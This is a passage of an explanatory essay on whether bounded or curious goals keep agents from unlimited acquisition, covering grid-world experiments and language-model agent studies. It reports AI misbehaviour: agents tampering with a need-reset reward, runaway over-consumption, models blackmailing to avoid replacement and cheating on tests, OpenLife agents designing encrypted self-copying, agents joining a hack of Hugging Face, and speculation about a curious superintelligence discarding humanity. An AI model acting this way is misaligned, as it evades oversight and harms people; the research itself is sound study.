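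A designer who only wants a quantity kept steady can avoid this problem, because the quantity doesn't have to be part of the agent. Ashby chose the homeostat's targets, and it kept to them without having any goal for its own future.

### A fixed target and a growing reserve

Any agent that keeps something in balance needs a continuing supply of energy, because a battery of any size eventually runs down. Jaeger points out that organisms must constantly exchange energy and materials with their surroundings. If disturbances are small and regular, a solar panel and a modest battery may be enough for as long as someone maintains them, and the goal is then self-sufficient. Rare, large disturbances are harder to handle.

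Suppose an agent has to keep a building at 20 degrees. Its regular fuel supply is enough for normal weather, but there is one cold spell a year that requires an unpredictable amount of extra fuel. The agent keeps R tonnes in store for this and refills the store after every cold spell. If a cold spell requires more than R tonnes of extra fuel, the building freezes. The amounts required by different cold spells are independent.

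If the store never grows, the building will eventually freeze, just as an agent that keeps pressing a risky button will eventually be destroyed. So if the designer wants at least a 99% chance that the building never freezes, the store has to keep growing. How fast it must grow depends on how much rarer cold spells become as they get larger. In mild country, the chance that a cold spell uses more than R tonnes might be 1/2ᴿ, so each extra tonne halves the risk. In harsh country it might be 1/R, so the agent has to double the store to halve the risk. The table gives one schedule for each case that meets the 99% standard.

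| Year | Mild country (tonnes) | Harsh country (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 165 |
| 100 | 22 | 1.65 million |
| 1,000,000 | 48 | 165 trillion |

The goal is almost self-sufficient in mild country, where the fuel needed for a million years would fit in a shed, but in harsh country the agent has to keep expanding. Other schedules could let the store grow more slowly, but a store that grew in proportion to the years would still fail eventually, because the yearly risks would shrink like 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, which add up without limit.

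The target stays the same throughout. The building starts at 20 degrees, so the initial drive is zero, and the cap on homeostatic reward means the agent's total reward can never exceed zero. The agent still keeps collecting fuel forever, purely to avoid losses. Knowledge and control are also useful to it, because it could store less fuel if it learned to forecast or prevent cold spells.

The harsh case would eventually reach a physical limit, because no cold spell on Earth could require 165 trillion tonnes of fuel to heat one building. But the agent acts on what it believes is possible, and it may correctly believe that very large disasters are only somewhat rarer than large ones.

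Dropping the demand for 99% safety forever helps only if storing fuel costs the agent something it cares about. If storage is free, another tonne always makes next year a little safer, and even an agent that heavily discounts the future will want it. Suppose instead that each tonne in store has a penalty of 1 point a year and a frozen building has a penalty of 10,000. In harsh country the expected penalty for a year is

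10,000/R + R

The total is lowest at 100 tonnes, where both parts are 100 and the total is 200. At 50 or 200 tonnes, it is 250. The agent therefore fills a store of 100 tonnes and stops. Pihlakas's proposal could also make the agent stop if the size of the store were one of the quantities with a target range.

The building still has a 1% chance of freezing each year, so the agent will probably fail within a century. That may be acceptable for a heated building. A machine whose first goal is to go on existing would instead be weighing its own destruction, and the larger the penalty it assigns to that, the more fuel it will store. If the penalty is a hundred times larger, the best store is ten times larger, and if no finite penalty is large enough, the machine will never have enough fuel.

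## Experiments with curious, influence-seeking and homeostatic agents

Most of the arguments about fuel stores, coins and telescopes assume an agent that does whatever best serves its goal. Real agents have to learn what to do, usually by trial and error, and they may learn to do something else. So when an agent behaves badly in an experiment, either the goal or the learning may be at fault. Small simulated worlds make it easier to tell which, because researchers can often calculate the best behaviour and compare it with what the agent does.

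### A television in the maze

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari video games. Each agent tried to predict the result of its next action and got more reward when its error was larger.

This worked surprisingly well. The better of the two main versions scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although it wasn't trained on points. In Super Mario Bros., one agent discovered 11 levels. Agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict. The games probably helped, because designers build them to lead players from one challenge to the next, so seeking something new often means making progress.

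Burda and colleagues used a maze of nine rooms, with a reward in the room furthest from the start, to show a weakness that the games hadn't revealed. Agents trained only on this reward never found it, while agents that were also curious usually learned to reach it every time. When Burda and colleagues added a television and an action that changed the channel at random, the curious agents learned drastically more slowly, though some still learned to reach the reward consistently with enough training.

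Random television channels keep surprising a curious agent even after it has learned what the corridors look like, so it keeps watching, just as the entropy seeker tosses a fair coin forever. The flaw is in the goal, since watching television earns the most curiosity reward. Poor learning can cause the same problem, because something predictable also looks random to an agent that can't work out its pattern.

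### Rewarding progress instead of surprise

One early fix made the agent predict only the features of a scene that its actions affect. This should make it ignore leaves blowing in the wind, but not a television whose channels it can change. One of the two kinds of agent in the maze test worked this way, and the television slowed it too. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) still lists noise from an agent's own actions as a weakness of such methods.

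Another fix is to train several models on the same experience and reward the agent for going where their predictions disagree. After enough random channels, the models all predict roughly the same average picture. Their predictions are wrong but they agree, so the television stops being rewarding. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, compared seven kinds of curiosity reward in small grid tasks, with and without a source of noise that responded to the agent's actions. With the noise, the methods that used only one model almost stopped solving the tasks, while their new method and an earlier one based on disagreement kept solving them.

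Designers can also reward an agent for improving its predictions. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, compare the error of the agent's current model with the error expected from the model before its last update. The agent gets a reward if the error in a corridor halves, but none if the error at the television stays the same. They tested this in a simulation of a car in a valley, with an extra action that froze the car and filled its sensors with random readings. The table gives the share of the car's possible positions and speeds that agents visited, averaged over five runs.

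| What the agent seeks | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in prediction | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement between models | 91% | 61% |
| Errors about what it can affect | 91% | 13% |

Seeking progress held up best against noise, though its lead over seeking disagreement was small compared with the variation between runs. Without noise, it explored less than the other two methods. An agent using another approach, in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), covered every square of a 256 × 256 grid despite a region of noise.

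The noisy television is therefore a good objection to rewarding prediction error but a weak one to curiosity in general, because an ideal information seeker would ignore the television from the start. Calculating information gain exactly is impractical for agents built from large neural networks, so designers have to approximate it. Hou and colleagues still describe reliable exploration around noise as an open problem.

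### An alarm that may never ring

Better learning wouldn't help if the goal favoured the wrong action. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) leaves learning out and calculates what agents would do if they pursued such goals perfectly.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. In inspection mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display stays dark. In play mode, the display responds to buttons with digits and random colours, according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent notices the alarm in either mode if it rings.

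Inspection is more informative than play in a strong sense. An agent that inspected could write a convincing record of what play would have been like, because it knows the display's rule and observes the same alarm. An agent that played can't write a convincing record of inspection, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent.

Viteri and colleagues prove that agents with any of three common goals choose play anyway:

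- An agent that seeks novelty gets a bonus for observations it has rarely made. The active display provides more variety, so the agent chooses play whenever it adds up its bonuses over 64 steps or more.
- An agent that seeks prediction error likes the random colours, as it would like the television. It chooses play at every discount rate.
- An agent that seeks empowerment wants the buttons to work. Each press determines a digit, which gives it 1 bit of influence while the display is on and none while it is dark.

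An information seeker does better. Suppose it believes that the alarm is as likely to ring eventually as never to ring, and that if it does ring, each extra step of delay is half as likely as the one before. The agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, and inspection removes 1 bit immediately, so it will inspect if it discounts the future at all.

Without discounting, the agent has no reason to inspect. It expects to gain 2 bits in total whichever mode it chooses, because an agent that skips inspection gradually becomes convinced that the alarm won't ring. After the alarm has stayed silent through ten chances to ring, the agent puts the probability of a later ring at about 1 in 1,000. But if the true delay is a million steps, the agent will spend nearly all that time almost certain, wrongly, that the alarm won't ring. The expected total doesn't reflect this failure because the agent considered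 such a long delay extremely unlikely.

This problem arises only if there are infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability, even the undiscounted total is always higher for the strictly more informative of two ways of acting. So information gain passes their test fairly well, as long as the designer discounts the future or keeps the list of hypotheses finite.

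Measures that look similar to information gain can fail. Suppose there are sixteen equally likely worlds, which four yes-or-no facts tell apart, and the agent's reward is the total absolute change in its probabilities. If it learns all four facts at once, one world's probability rises by 15/16 and the others fall by a total of 15/16, for a reward of 1.875. If it instead learns only three of the facts, one at a time, each fact halves the number of worlds left and gives a reward of 1, for a total of 3. This agent would therefore choose to learn three facts, while an agent seeking information would choose all four because they provide 4 bits rather than 3.

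### Roaming and settling down

The empowerment seeker in the alarm example values working buttons whether or not it presses them. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) proposes the maximum occupancy principle, which instead rewards an agent for using its options. The agent tries to make its future path through actions and situations as varied as possible. If it chooses among five actions with equal probability, it receives a reward of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, at each step. A dead agent has only one available action and receives no reward, so the agent has a reason to eat even without a built-in preference for food.

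*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares this goal with active inference and empowerment. The agents live in a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each source is sometimes empty, and an agent can tell only by going there. An agent can store up to 30 units of energy and dies if it runs out. Each step uses 1 unit, and a meal restores up to 15.

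When the occupancy agent has more than about 15 units of energy, it wanders across the grid and often switches between food sources. When it has less, it heads for food. The active inference agent's behaviour depends on how much randomness its designer allows. At the setting where it lived about as long as the occupancy agent, it made 3.8 trips between the sources per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the occupancy agent. With very little randomness, it spent 99.8% of its time at one source and lived for about 4,900 steps, roughly nine times as long as at the most random setting.

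Staying near food lets the active inference agent avoid starvation and satisfy its curiosity, because it can learn about the food from its observations only at a food source. But the comparison depends partly on the penalty for dying. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set it at 100 because the penalty implied by the agent's stated preferences, about 1,382, made the agent very cautious. With a penalty of zero, many versions of the agent did better by starving.

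The empowerment agent also went to one food source and stayed nearby. Empowerment depends on the options an agent has, whether or not it uses them, so the agent can stay in the place with the most options once it finds it. Near food, its moves affect its energy as well as its position, which gives it more distinguishable outcomes to choose from. Elsewhere, it loses one unit of energy per step whatever it does.

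The agent's short horizon also kept it from roaming. It looked five steps ahead, and in five steps from one food source it could reach 19 of the 25 squares but not the other source, which was eight steps away. Looking ten steps ahead would have let it consider both sources, but it would have had to compare nearly 10 million sequences of moves in each situation instead of 3,125, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote judged this too much computation.

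The agent settles down because no other square within its horizon offers more influence, not because it has had enough. If it could plant a third food source or build itself a faster body, the same goal would give it a reason to do so.

Roaming isn't necessarily a good way to learn, either. In a separate example with five possible situations, Viteri and colleagues show that an occupancy agent scores best on its own objective when it checks the one unknown fact about its world only a third of the time. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect the active inference agent, however, to explore widely in a world with many things to be uncertain about, instead of just two food sources.

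### A capped reward that kept agents from learning

Metoyer gave agents a homeostatic goal alongside an ordinary task. In the first task, DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. It gets a reward of nearly 1 if it finishes quickly and 0.1 if it finishes at the last moment.

The agent also has three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows with time, and the agent gets a reward for relieving it. The drive is the sum of the squares of the needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Because of the cap on homeostatic reward, the agent can get at most 0.75 from relieving needs in one attempt at the task.

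These needs helped the agents learn. With a standard training algorithm called PPO, 11 of 20 agents solved DoorKey for the task reward alone, and all 20 did so when they also had slowly growing needs. (Metoyer counted an agent as having solved the task if it succeeded at least 90% of the time at the end of training.)

Metoyer then made one of the agent's seven actions, which had previously done nothing, reset all three needs to zero. With this action, 2 of 80 agents solved DoorKey, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, KeyCorridor, where the agent has to fetch a ball from behind a locked door, none of 20 agents succeeded with the reset, while all 20 succeeded without it.

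The agents would have received much more reward by doing the task, although their behavior looks like that of an agent that has found an easy source of satisfaction and lost interest in its work. An agent can reset its needs on the first step for a reward of 0.75 and then solve the task for about 0.97 more, since a typical layout takes 17 steps. The total is about 1.7 before discounting, while an agent that never solves the task can get at most 0.75.

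Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that every one had a solution that beat the cap. In DoorKey with the reset action, the best solution was worth at least 1.46 after discounting, while the trained agents averaged about 0.7. This calculation assumes the agent can see the whole grid, but the trained agents could see only part of it. This difference probably doesn't matter much, because agents with the same limited view and no reset action learned to finish DoorKey in about 20 steps.

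The agents therefore failed because of how they learned, not because of their objective. They didn't learn to press the reset button constantly, either. At the end of training, they were still choosing among their seven actions almost at random. An agent acting at random would press the button on 14% of steps, and these agents typically pressed it on 6% to 27%, depending on the settings. They picked up the key in most attempts but seldom opened the door. Of the 77 agents that reached the goal at some point and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn how to reach it.

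Metoyer suggests an explanation but didn't test it. An agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in a full-length attempt, so its needs stay low and it already collects most of the 0.75. After that, it mainly learns from its needs when to press the button, rather than how to reach the key and the door. The frequent small rewards from pressing may also make it harder to learn from the rare reward for reaching the goal. This seems plausible, but Metoyer used only one learning algorithm and barely varied its settings. Metoyer didn't test changes to how strongly the algorithm encourages random behaviour, which might make a large difference.

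### Charging for the reset

Charging the agent for each press brought the task back. The table gives the results for DoorKey with slowly growing needs.

| Charge per press | Agents that solved the task | Median presses per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0 |

At a charge of 0.01 per press, 27 presses total only 0.27. At 0.1, they would total 2.7, much more than the agent could ever gain from its needs. Agents facing the 0.1 charge still learned more slowly than agents that had no reset action. A charge is also useful only if the designer knows which action to charge for, and a designer who knew that could often remove the action instead.

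Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of experiments, and the results did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses. One was that a charge of 0.1 would be too small, so that only about 3 of 20 agents would solve the task, but all 20 did. Another was that many of the failing agents would partly learn the task and then abandon it, which happened in only those 7 cases. A third was that a standard rescaling step in the training algorithm would make repeated pressing more common, but every agent with the button pressed it repeatedly with or without this step.

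Several other failed predictions concerned "farming", where an agent drops the key and picks it up again because each pick-up relieves a need. In DoorKey, farming became more common when needs grew faster, and at one setting 18 of 20 agents did it. Farming was another failure of learning, since the farmers' other two needs stayed high and they ended up with less reward than they could have had. Metoyer's formula for how tempting farming would be didn't predict which agents would farm. Larger rewards for relief were supposed to increase farming, but when Metoyer turned the rescaling off, no agent with needs farmed at any size of reward.

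Metoyer also suspected that agents fell into farming because they discovered it before they found the goal. Starting them in the goal's room early in training should then have helped, but 10 of 20 still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 otherwise. In KeyCorridor, Metoyer predicted that 12 of 20 agents would farm when needs grew fastest. Some tried it early in training, but none was still farming at the end. (The remaining failure was partly one of measurement, because the rule for spotting farmers also caught agents that were just using up time.)

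Of the predictions that failed, the most important for homeostatic goals was that growing needs would speed up learning. Agents whose needs grew back learned no faster than agents whose needs stayed relieved. The benefit seems to have come from rewarding the agent once for each useful step, such as picking up the key, rather than from keeping anything in balance. When Metoyer removed every need except the one for new views, 11 of 20 agents solved DoorKey if that need grew slowly, and none did if it grew faster. With an ordinary bonus for new views, 17 of 20 solved it.

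### From small worlds to capable agents

A single small world can refute a general claim. Metoyer's grid refutes the idea that a capped reward keeps a learner on its task, and the alarm refutes the idea that seeking novelty or influence always leads to learning. Neither shows how common such failures are, since researchers usually build these worlds to expose a problem. For example, Burda and colleagues added their television only because they had not seen this problem in the games.

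Making an agent more capable should help if it has failed to learn what its goal requires, but not if the goal requires the wrong thing. An agent that could plan ahead in Metoyer's grid would press the button once or twice and then fetch the key, so the problem would probably disappear. In the alarm example, even a perfect planner that seeks novelty or influence still skips the inspection.

The needs in Metoyer's grid are also unusually easy to tamper with. The reset is one of seven actions, so an agent acting at random will find it within a few steps. Tampering with a real system's reward might take considerable skill, in which case capable agents might manage it but weak ones never would. Solving the task stayed optimal partly because the reset couldn't change the task reward. If the reset could have supplied that reward too, even a perfect planner might have ignored the door.

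These worlds leave out most of what makes unlimited acquisition worrying. A grid has a fixed number of squares, and the agents in it can't copy themselves, earn money or build better sensors. So an agent that settles beside its food hasn't shown restraint about resources, because there were none to take. The grids with food or keys also contain no bystanders whose influence an agent could take away.

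Most of these agents also started training with no knowledge of the world, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about keys, doors and reward tampering before anyone gives it a goal.

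## What language-model agents do when goals are open or bounded

Developers train a language model first to continue human text and then to follow instructions. To turn it into an agent, they run it in a loop where it reads a description of its situation, names an action and reads the result. Its goal is usually a few sentences in a prompt, which it interprets using what it learned in training, and nobody writes a utility function for it.

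If a language-model agent takes more than its task needs, it may be pursuing influence for its own sake, pursuing it as a means to the task, or repeating a habit left by training. An agent that pursues influence for its own sake should seek it across many different tasks and even when it has no task. An agent that pursues it only as a means should stop when the task no longer needs it. A habit can continue even when it spoils the task.

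### Too many potatoes

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can pursue homeostatic goals. In one task, the model had to keep two independent quantities near their targets while random changes pushed them up and down. At each step it chose how much of each to consume, then saw rewards that penalised both excess and shortage. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each did ten 100-step trials on each of four tasks.

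The results don't include failure rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that averages would hide the pattern, because runs go wrong at different steps and over different quantities. These verdicts are in the code repository, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*.

| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest a crop that regrows | Partly failed | Partly failed |
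| Keep one quantity on target | Generally succeeded | Generally succeeded |
| Keep two quantities on target | Failed, sometimes extremely | Failed |
| Balance two harvests with diminishing returns | Failed | Mostly succeeded, but only with a hint to balance them |

Many failures came after a period of success. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near their targets for about 40 steps, then went on consuming for the second one when it already had too much. It ended 227 units over. In another run, its consumption for the second quantity rose from 15 to 20 to 25 and, with a few interruptions, reached 325 per step. That quantity ended almost 11,000 units above its target. (The model couldn't consume a negative amount, so only random changes could reduce an excess, but it could have stopped adding to it.)

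The details suggest that the model was not pursuing ever more consumption as a goal, although its behavior looks that way. At the end of both runs, it was still correcting the first quantity. When that quantity fell 6 units below its target on the second-last step of the runaway trial, the model consumed exactly 6 units for it. An agent pursuing consumption for its own sake would have no reason to treat the two quantities so differently. The excess consumption did not serve the task either, since it reduced the reward.

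A habit of continuing patterns fits this behavior better. A text predictor can easily continue the series 15, 20, 25. In the harvesting task, where the model could take at most 10 units per step, one run of GPT-4o mini split its harvest 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and so on until it reached 0 and 10, where it stayed. It took no more in total than a balanced harvester would have. A later abstract for *BioBlue* proposes a similar explanation, that models increasingly copy the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. It doesn't explain why this happens only when there are several objectives.

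Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught the models to maximise when they are confused, which could explain why the errors so often go upwards. But agents that fail in other long tasks don't always acquire more. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, failing agents forget orders or misread delivery schedules and seldom recover. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports no clear link between these breakdowns and the model running out of room for its history. BioBlue's failures also came long before the models ran out of room.

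Both BioBlue models are small and date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about how often current models fail. But they show that a correctly written bounded goal doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour, since the agent may stop following it.

### Left without a task

If language models wanted knowledge or influence for their own sake, we might expect them to pursue it when they have no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The agents kept a memory between cycles and could message a human operator. The prompt gave them no task and allowed them to do what they wanted.

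In seven runs the agent produced a project, in four it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in seven it turned to philosophy about its own nature. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, while all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 led to philosophy. Since every model got the same prompt, the differences probably come from training. But the prompt called the agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so exploration itself was to be expected.

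Some of this resembles knowledge seeking. One o3 agent set out to build "a rich knowledge base", spent its cycles on ant colonies, and eventually designed an algorithm that used a repellent scent. But its knowledge of ants came from its training, and its only outside source of information was the operator. The o3 agents sent the operator an average of 0.7 messages per run, which is very few for an agent that wants to learn about its environment. A Gemini agent came closer to seeking knowledge when it predicted its first action in the next cycle and then found that the prediction was wrong.

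No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session. The agents could have asked, and the Claude Sonnet 4 agents sent the operator more than eight messages per run, so the lack of such requests is some evidence against a general desire for influence. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for what the agents did.

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models a folder of invented public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals, and up to 50 turns. In 1,800 runs with open prompts such as "Do what you want", 97% of agents read the records, but only 19% produced a file or set themselves a task. In 80% of runs, the agent wrote nothing and continued until it reached the turn or time limit.

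This much reading could reflect curiosity, but more than a quarter of all turns went to rereading files, which teaches an agent nothing new if it remembers them. Rereading still doesn't rule out a desire for knowledge, because an ideal information seeker that had read everything would have no preference about what to do next.

Better evidence comes from 600 runs in which the agents had to write a short summary of the files. Half of these agents never opened the records, although most had many turns left. An agent that wanted to know what was in the records would have looked. The models seem to read when a prompt suggests looking around and to stop once they have something to submit.

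They showed little interest in control. Testing the limits of the environment took up 0.7% of turns and mostly consisted of reasoning about blocked software. It happened 0.87 times per run in an almost empty folder and 0.34 times when there were records to read. An explicit task reduced it by about as much, which suggests that the agents did it for lack of anything else to do. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, as one might expect from a model trained to serve users. (It had no way to ask for one.)

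Habits from training therefore explain these results better than a desire for knowledge or control. Results also varied more between models than between prompts. The share of open-ended runs that produced something ranged from 0% to 90% across models. Developers who want a more independent agent may have to design it that way. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), for example, describes an agent that reads a user's prompts and feedback but sets its own task.

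As in the grid worlds, however, these agents had little to acquire, so their restraint was easy.

### Told to stay alive

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents internet access, ways to receive payments and a budget that shrank with each call to the model. An agent that ran out of money would stop running, which counted as death. The experiment had lasted about twelve weeks when they reported on it.

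The software's standard prompt told each agent that it was an assistant with no independent goals and must not pursue self-preservation, resources or power. In April, Masumori and colleagues removed these instructions, told the agents that they were "artificial life", and relabelled their transcripts. The agents then sent many more messages on their own initiative. Several changes came close together, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from removing the ban.

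Unlike Szeider's agents, these agents asked for new tools. They also designed a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere once the others agreed that its host had died. But their situation gave them a reason to do so, because survival depended on resources. One of their support programs also had the job of noticing missing skills and asking a human for help. The agents may have sought influence as a means to a goal that people had given them, which explains their behavior at least as well as a desire of their own would.

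The agents were not very good at acquiring resources. None earned enough to keep itself running, and Masumori and colleagues eventually provided a basic income of $15 a day. The first money any agent earned for itself was $5, from a stranger who bought a book of its essays. Another agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music, which an agent that wanted only money or power would be unlikely to do.

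Masumori and colleagues saw no agent try to seize resources or escape containment. They don't present this as a safety guarantee, since people monitored the agents and could stop any of them.

In an earlier simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, agents short of resources sometimes put their own survival ahead of their assigned task and attacked competitors. This behaviour is harder to explain as a means to the task. The agents may have wanted to survive for its own sake, or they may have been following a pattern from the many stories in their training text where characters fight over food. The OpenLife agents' behaviour doesn't show which explanation is right, because their prompts and surroundings kept reminding them of survival.

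### Measuring influence from behaviour

Instead of the influence an agent could have, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate the influence in its recorded behaviour. They call this effective empowerment:

effective empowerment = average of I(action; later state, given the current state)

Suppose a web page links to two other pages. An agent that follows each link half the time has 1 bit of effective empowerment at that step, while one that always follows the same link has 0 bits, even though it could have chosen the other.

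Calculating this directly is impractical for web pages, because there are too many possible texts and different wordings can describe the same state. Song and colleagues therefore train a neural network to pick out the text that really followed a given moment from texts taken from other runs. One version of the test includes the agent's action and another leaves it out. The more the action helps, the more influence it had. In two simple games where they could also calculate the answer directly, the estimates put situations in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two orderings match exactly.)

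They then compared four models on copies of real websites. On three of the four sites, models with higher effective empowerment also tended to earn more task reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth, a shopping site, the two were almost unrelated, perhaps because the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices. When they pooled all the sites, the correlation fell to 0.39. The measure is useful for comparing agents on similar tasks, but it is a rough guide to general ability.

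An agent can have high influence while failing its task. In a customer-service test where every model did badly, smaller models scored higher on influence because they invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages. On a copy of the discussion site Reddit, one Qwen model left the test site in 40% of runs and visited real websites, which raised its influence score without helping it succeed. It may have done so simply because the real site's address is probably far more common in its training text than the test site's, but Song and colleagues don't test this.

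In another experiment, GPT-4o had to find login details on a hidden page before it could do its work. It logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid details had an average estimated effective empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The estimate can be negative, although the exact value can't. Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to notice when an agent gains access to something important.

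That could help, but a jump doesn't show why the agent wanted access. The task required the login, so wanting access as a means is enough to explain it. One could look for evidence of anything more by giving the agent a way to finish the task without logging in and seeing whether it logged in anyway.

A low score isn't reassuring either. Suppose three quarters of runs enter the right password and only those runs reach the pages behind it. By the exact formula, entering the password scores log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. If every run enters it, the score is zero, because the action no longer distinguishes between runs. A monitor that relied on this measure alone could miss an agent that gained the same unnecessary access in every run.

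### When agents take more than the task needs

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. According to *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), this goal came from another AI agent, not a human.

For most of these agents, access was a means to a goal they had been given. They seem to have accepted that goal out of a habit of following instructions, whoever sends them. An OpenLife agent showed the same weakness on a small scale when it ran a command using an access key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent the email. This doesn't explain why the first agent supplied the goal, though it might have done so to get access for some task of its own.

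In laboratory tests, models have also tried to gain influence over people. Masumori and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report of models that used blackmail to avoid being replaced. These models may have protected themselves to complete a task, out of a desire to continue, or by following a pattern learned from fiction. Later research at Anthropic, which Pihlakas and colleagues quote, found that a model's internal representation of desperation helps cause such blackmail, as well as cheating by models that repeatedly fail software tests.

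Cheating on a test can be explained as a means of passing it. The role of desperation suggests that training on human text also matters, because desperate people threaten and cheat too. Both findings can be explained without a general desire for influence, though they don't rule one out. A model could develop such a desire if training often rewarded gaining influence, much as the key-collecting agent learned to pursue keys.

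What agents write while they work may be the best evidence of their motives. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied on transcripts in which the agents reasoned about how to carry out the attack. But Levine notes that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, so future investigators may have less of this evidence.

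## Whether such agents could share a world with people

People can still switch off most of the AI agents they run. But according to the Chinese site 虎嗅网, Musk thinks people won't be able to control machines vastly more intelligent than they are, so their safety will depend on the machines' goals. He plans to make AI as curious and truthful as possible, because he expects a curious AI to find people interesting and therefore preserve them.

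### Musk's plan

Musk said in 2023 that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He thought all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together were probably less interesting than humanity.

He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, because someone would have to choose whose morality to use and because he feared that an AI taught to be good would also have learned how to be the opposite. He called the second concern the Waluigi problem, after the villainous double of a video game character. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes both reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) and answers that the second would apply to curiosity too. If goals flip so easily, a maximally curious AI could turn into one that prefers moon dust to cities.

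The plan has changed little since. By late 2025 Musk had added some appreciation of beauty, and Newsio (2025) quotes him as saying that humanity's continuation is more interesting to see than its end. In October 2026 he argued that developers shouldn't force a model to accept contradictions. His example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew because it has been ordered both to deliver them and to hide the mission's purpose from them. The example is a good reason to avoid training an AI to lie, but it doesn't bear on whether a curious AI would spare anyone. On that question, 虎嗅网 summarises him as expecting AI to value human civilisation as a specimen of evolution, and to watch people from a distance as people watch chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

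In an interview with Tablet magazine in December 2026, Musk also praised an idea he had heard years earlier at a safety meeting in Puerto Rico, that AI should maximise humanity's total freedom of action. This goal differs from curiosity because an AI that pursued it would still try to expand what people could do after it had nothing left to learn from them. 虎嗅网 reports that Musk's favourite future is the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent machines look after people and help them flourish.

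### Why being interesting may not be enough

Alexander writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the ...". A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or it might make half of humanity happy and the other half miserable, as a control group. Musk's comparison of people with asteroids shows at most that an AI would study people first.

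An ideal information seeker can also lose interest in what it is watching. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they had found out, they went back to timing how long rats struggle before they drown. Suppose the agent can either watch a colony or take it apart, and taking it apart would yield 5 bits at once but nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, waiting a year reduces the value of those 5 bits to 4.5, so the agent waits only while it expects to learn more than half a bit from another year of watching. If the colony yields 3 bits in the first year and half as much in each year after that, the agent watches for three years and then takes it apart. If the colony keeps yielding 3 bits a year, the agent never takes it apart.

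So a lot depends on whether people would keep surprising a superintelligence. Musk himself finds many people predictable. *Elon Musk Says Common People Are Just NPCs With Limited Dialogue Trees* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he told Tablet a "lot of people seem like NPCs", meaning the background characters in video games who have only a few lines. The remark was offhand, and he added that these people are definitely human. But a much cleverer observer would presumably find many more people predictable than he does.

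An AI might also find a more efficient way to study people than letting them live. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand, learn the general principles and then run simulations. These might be as crude as SimCity, a game that models little about its citizens beyond their traffic preferences. After a thousand years of studying people, the AI might find intelligent lizards more interesting and replace everyone with those. Being more interesting than rocks would therefore not be enough to protect people, who would have to be more interesting than anything else the AI could make out of the same matter.

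All this assumes that developers can make an AI curious in the sense they intend, and Astral Codex Ten argues that they can't. Training rewards curious behaviour, which many different goals would produce. Suppose an AI passes every test by uncovering lost cities in Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. It may have learned to want certainty about every atom in the solar system, which is easiest to reach if the solar system is empty. Or it may be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate what it is studying.

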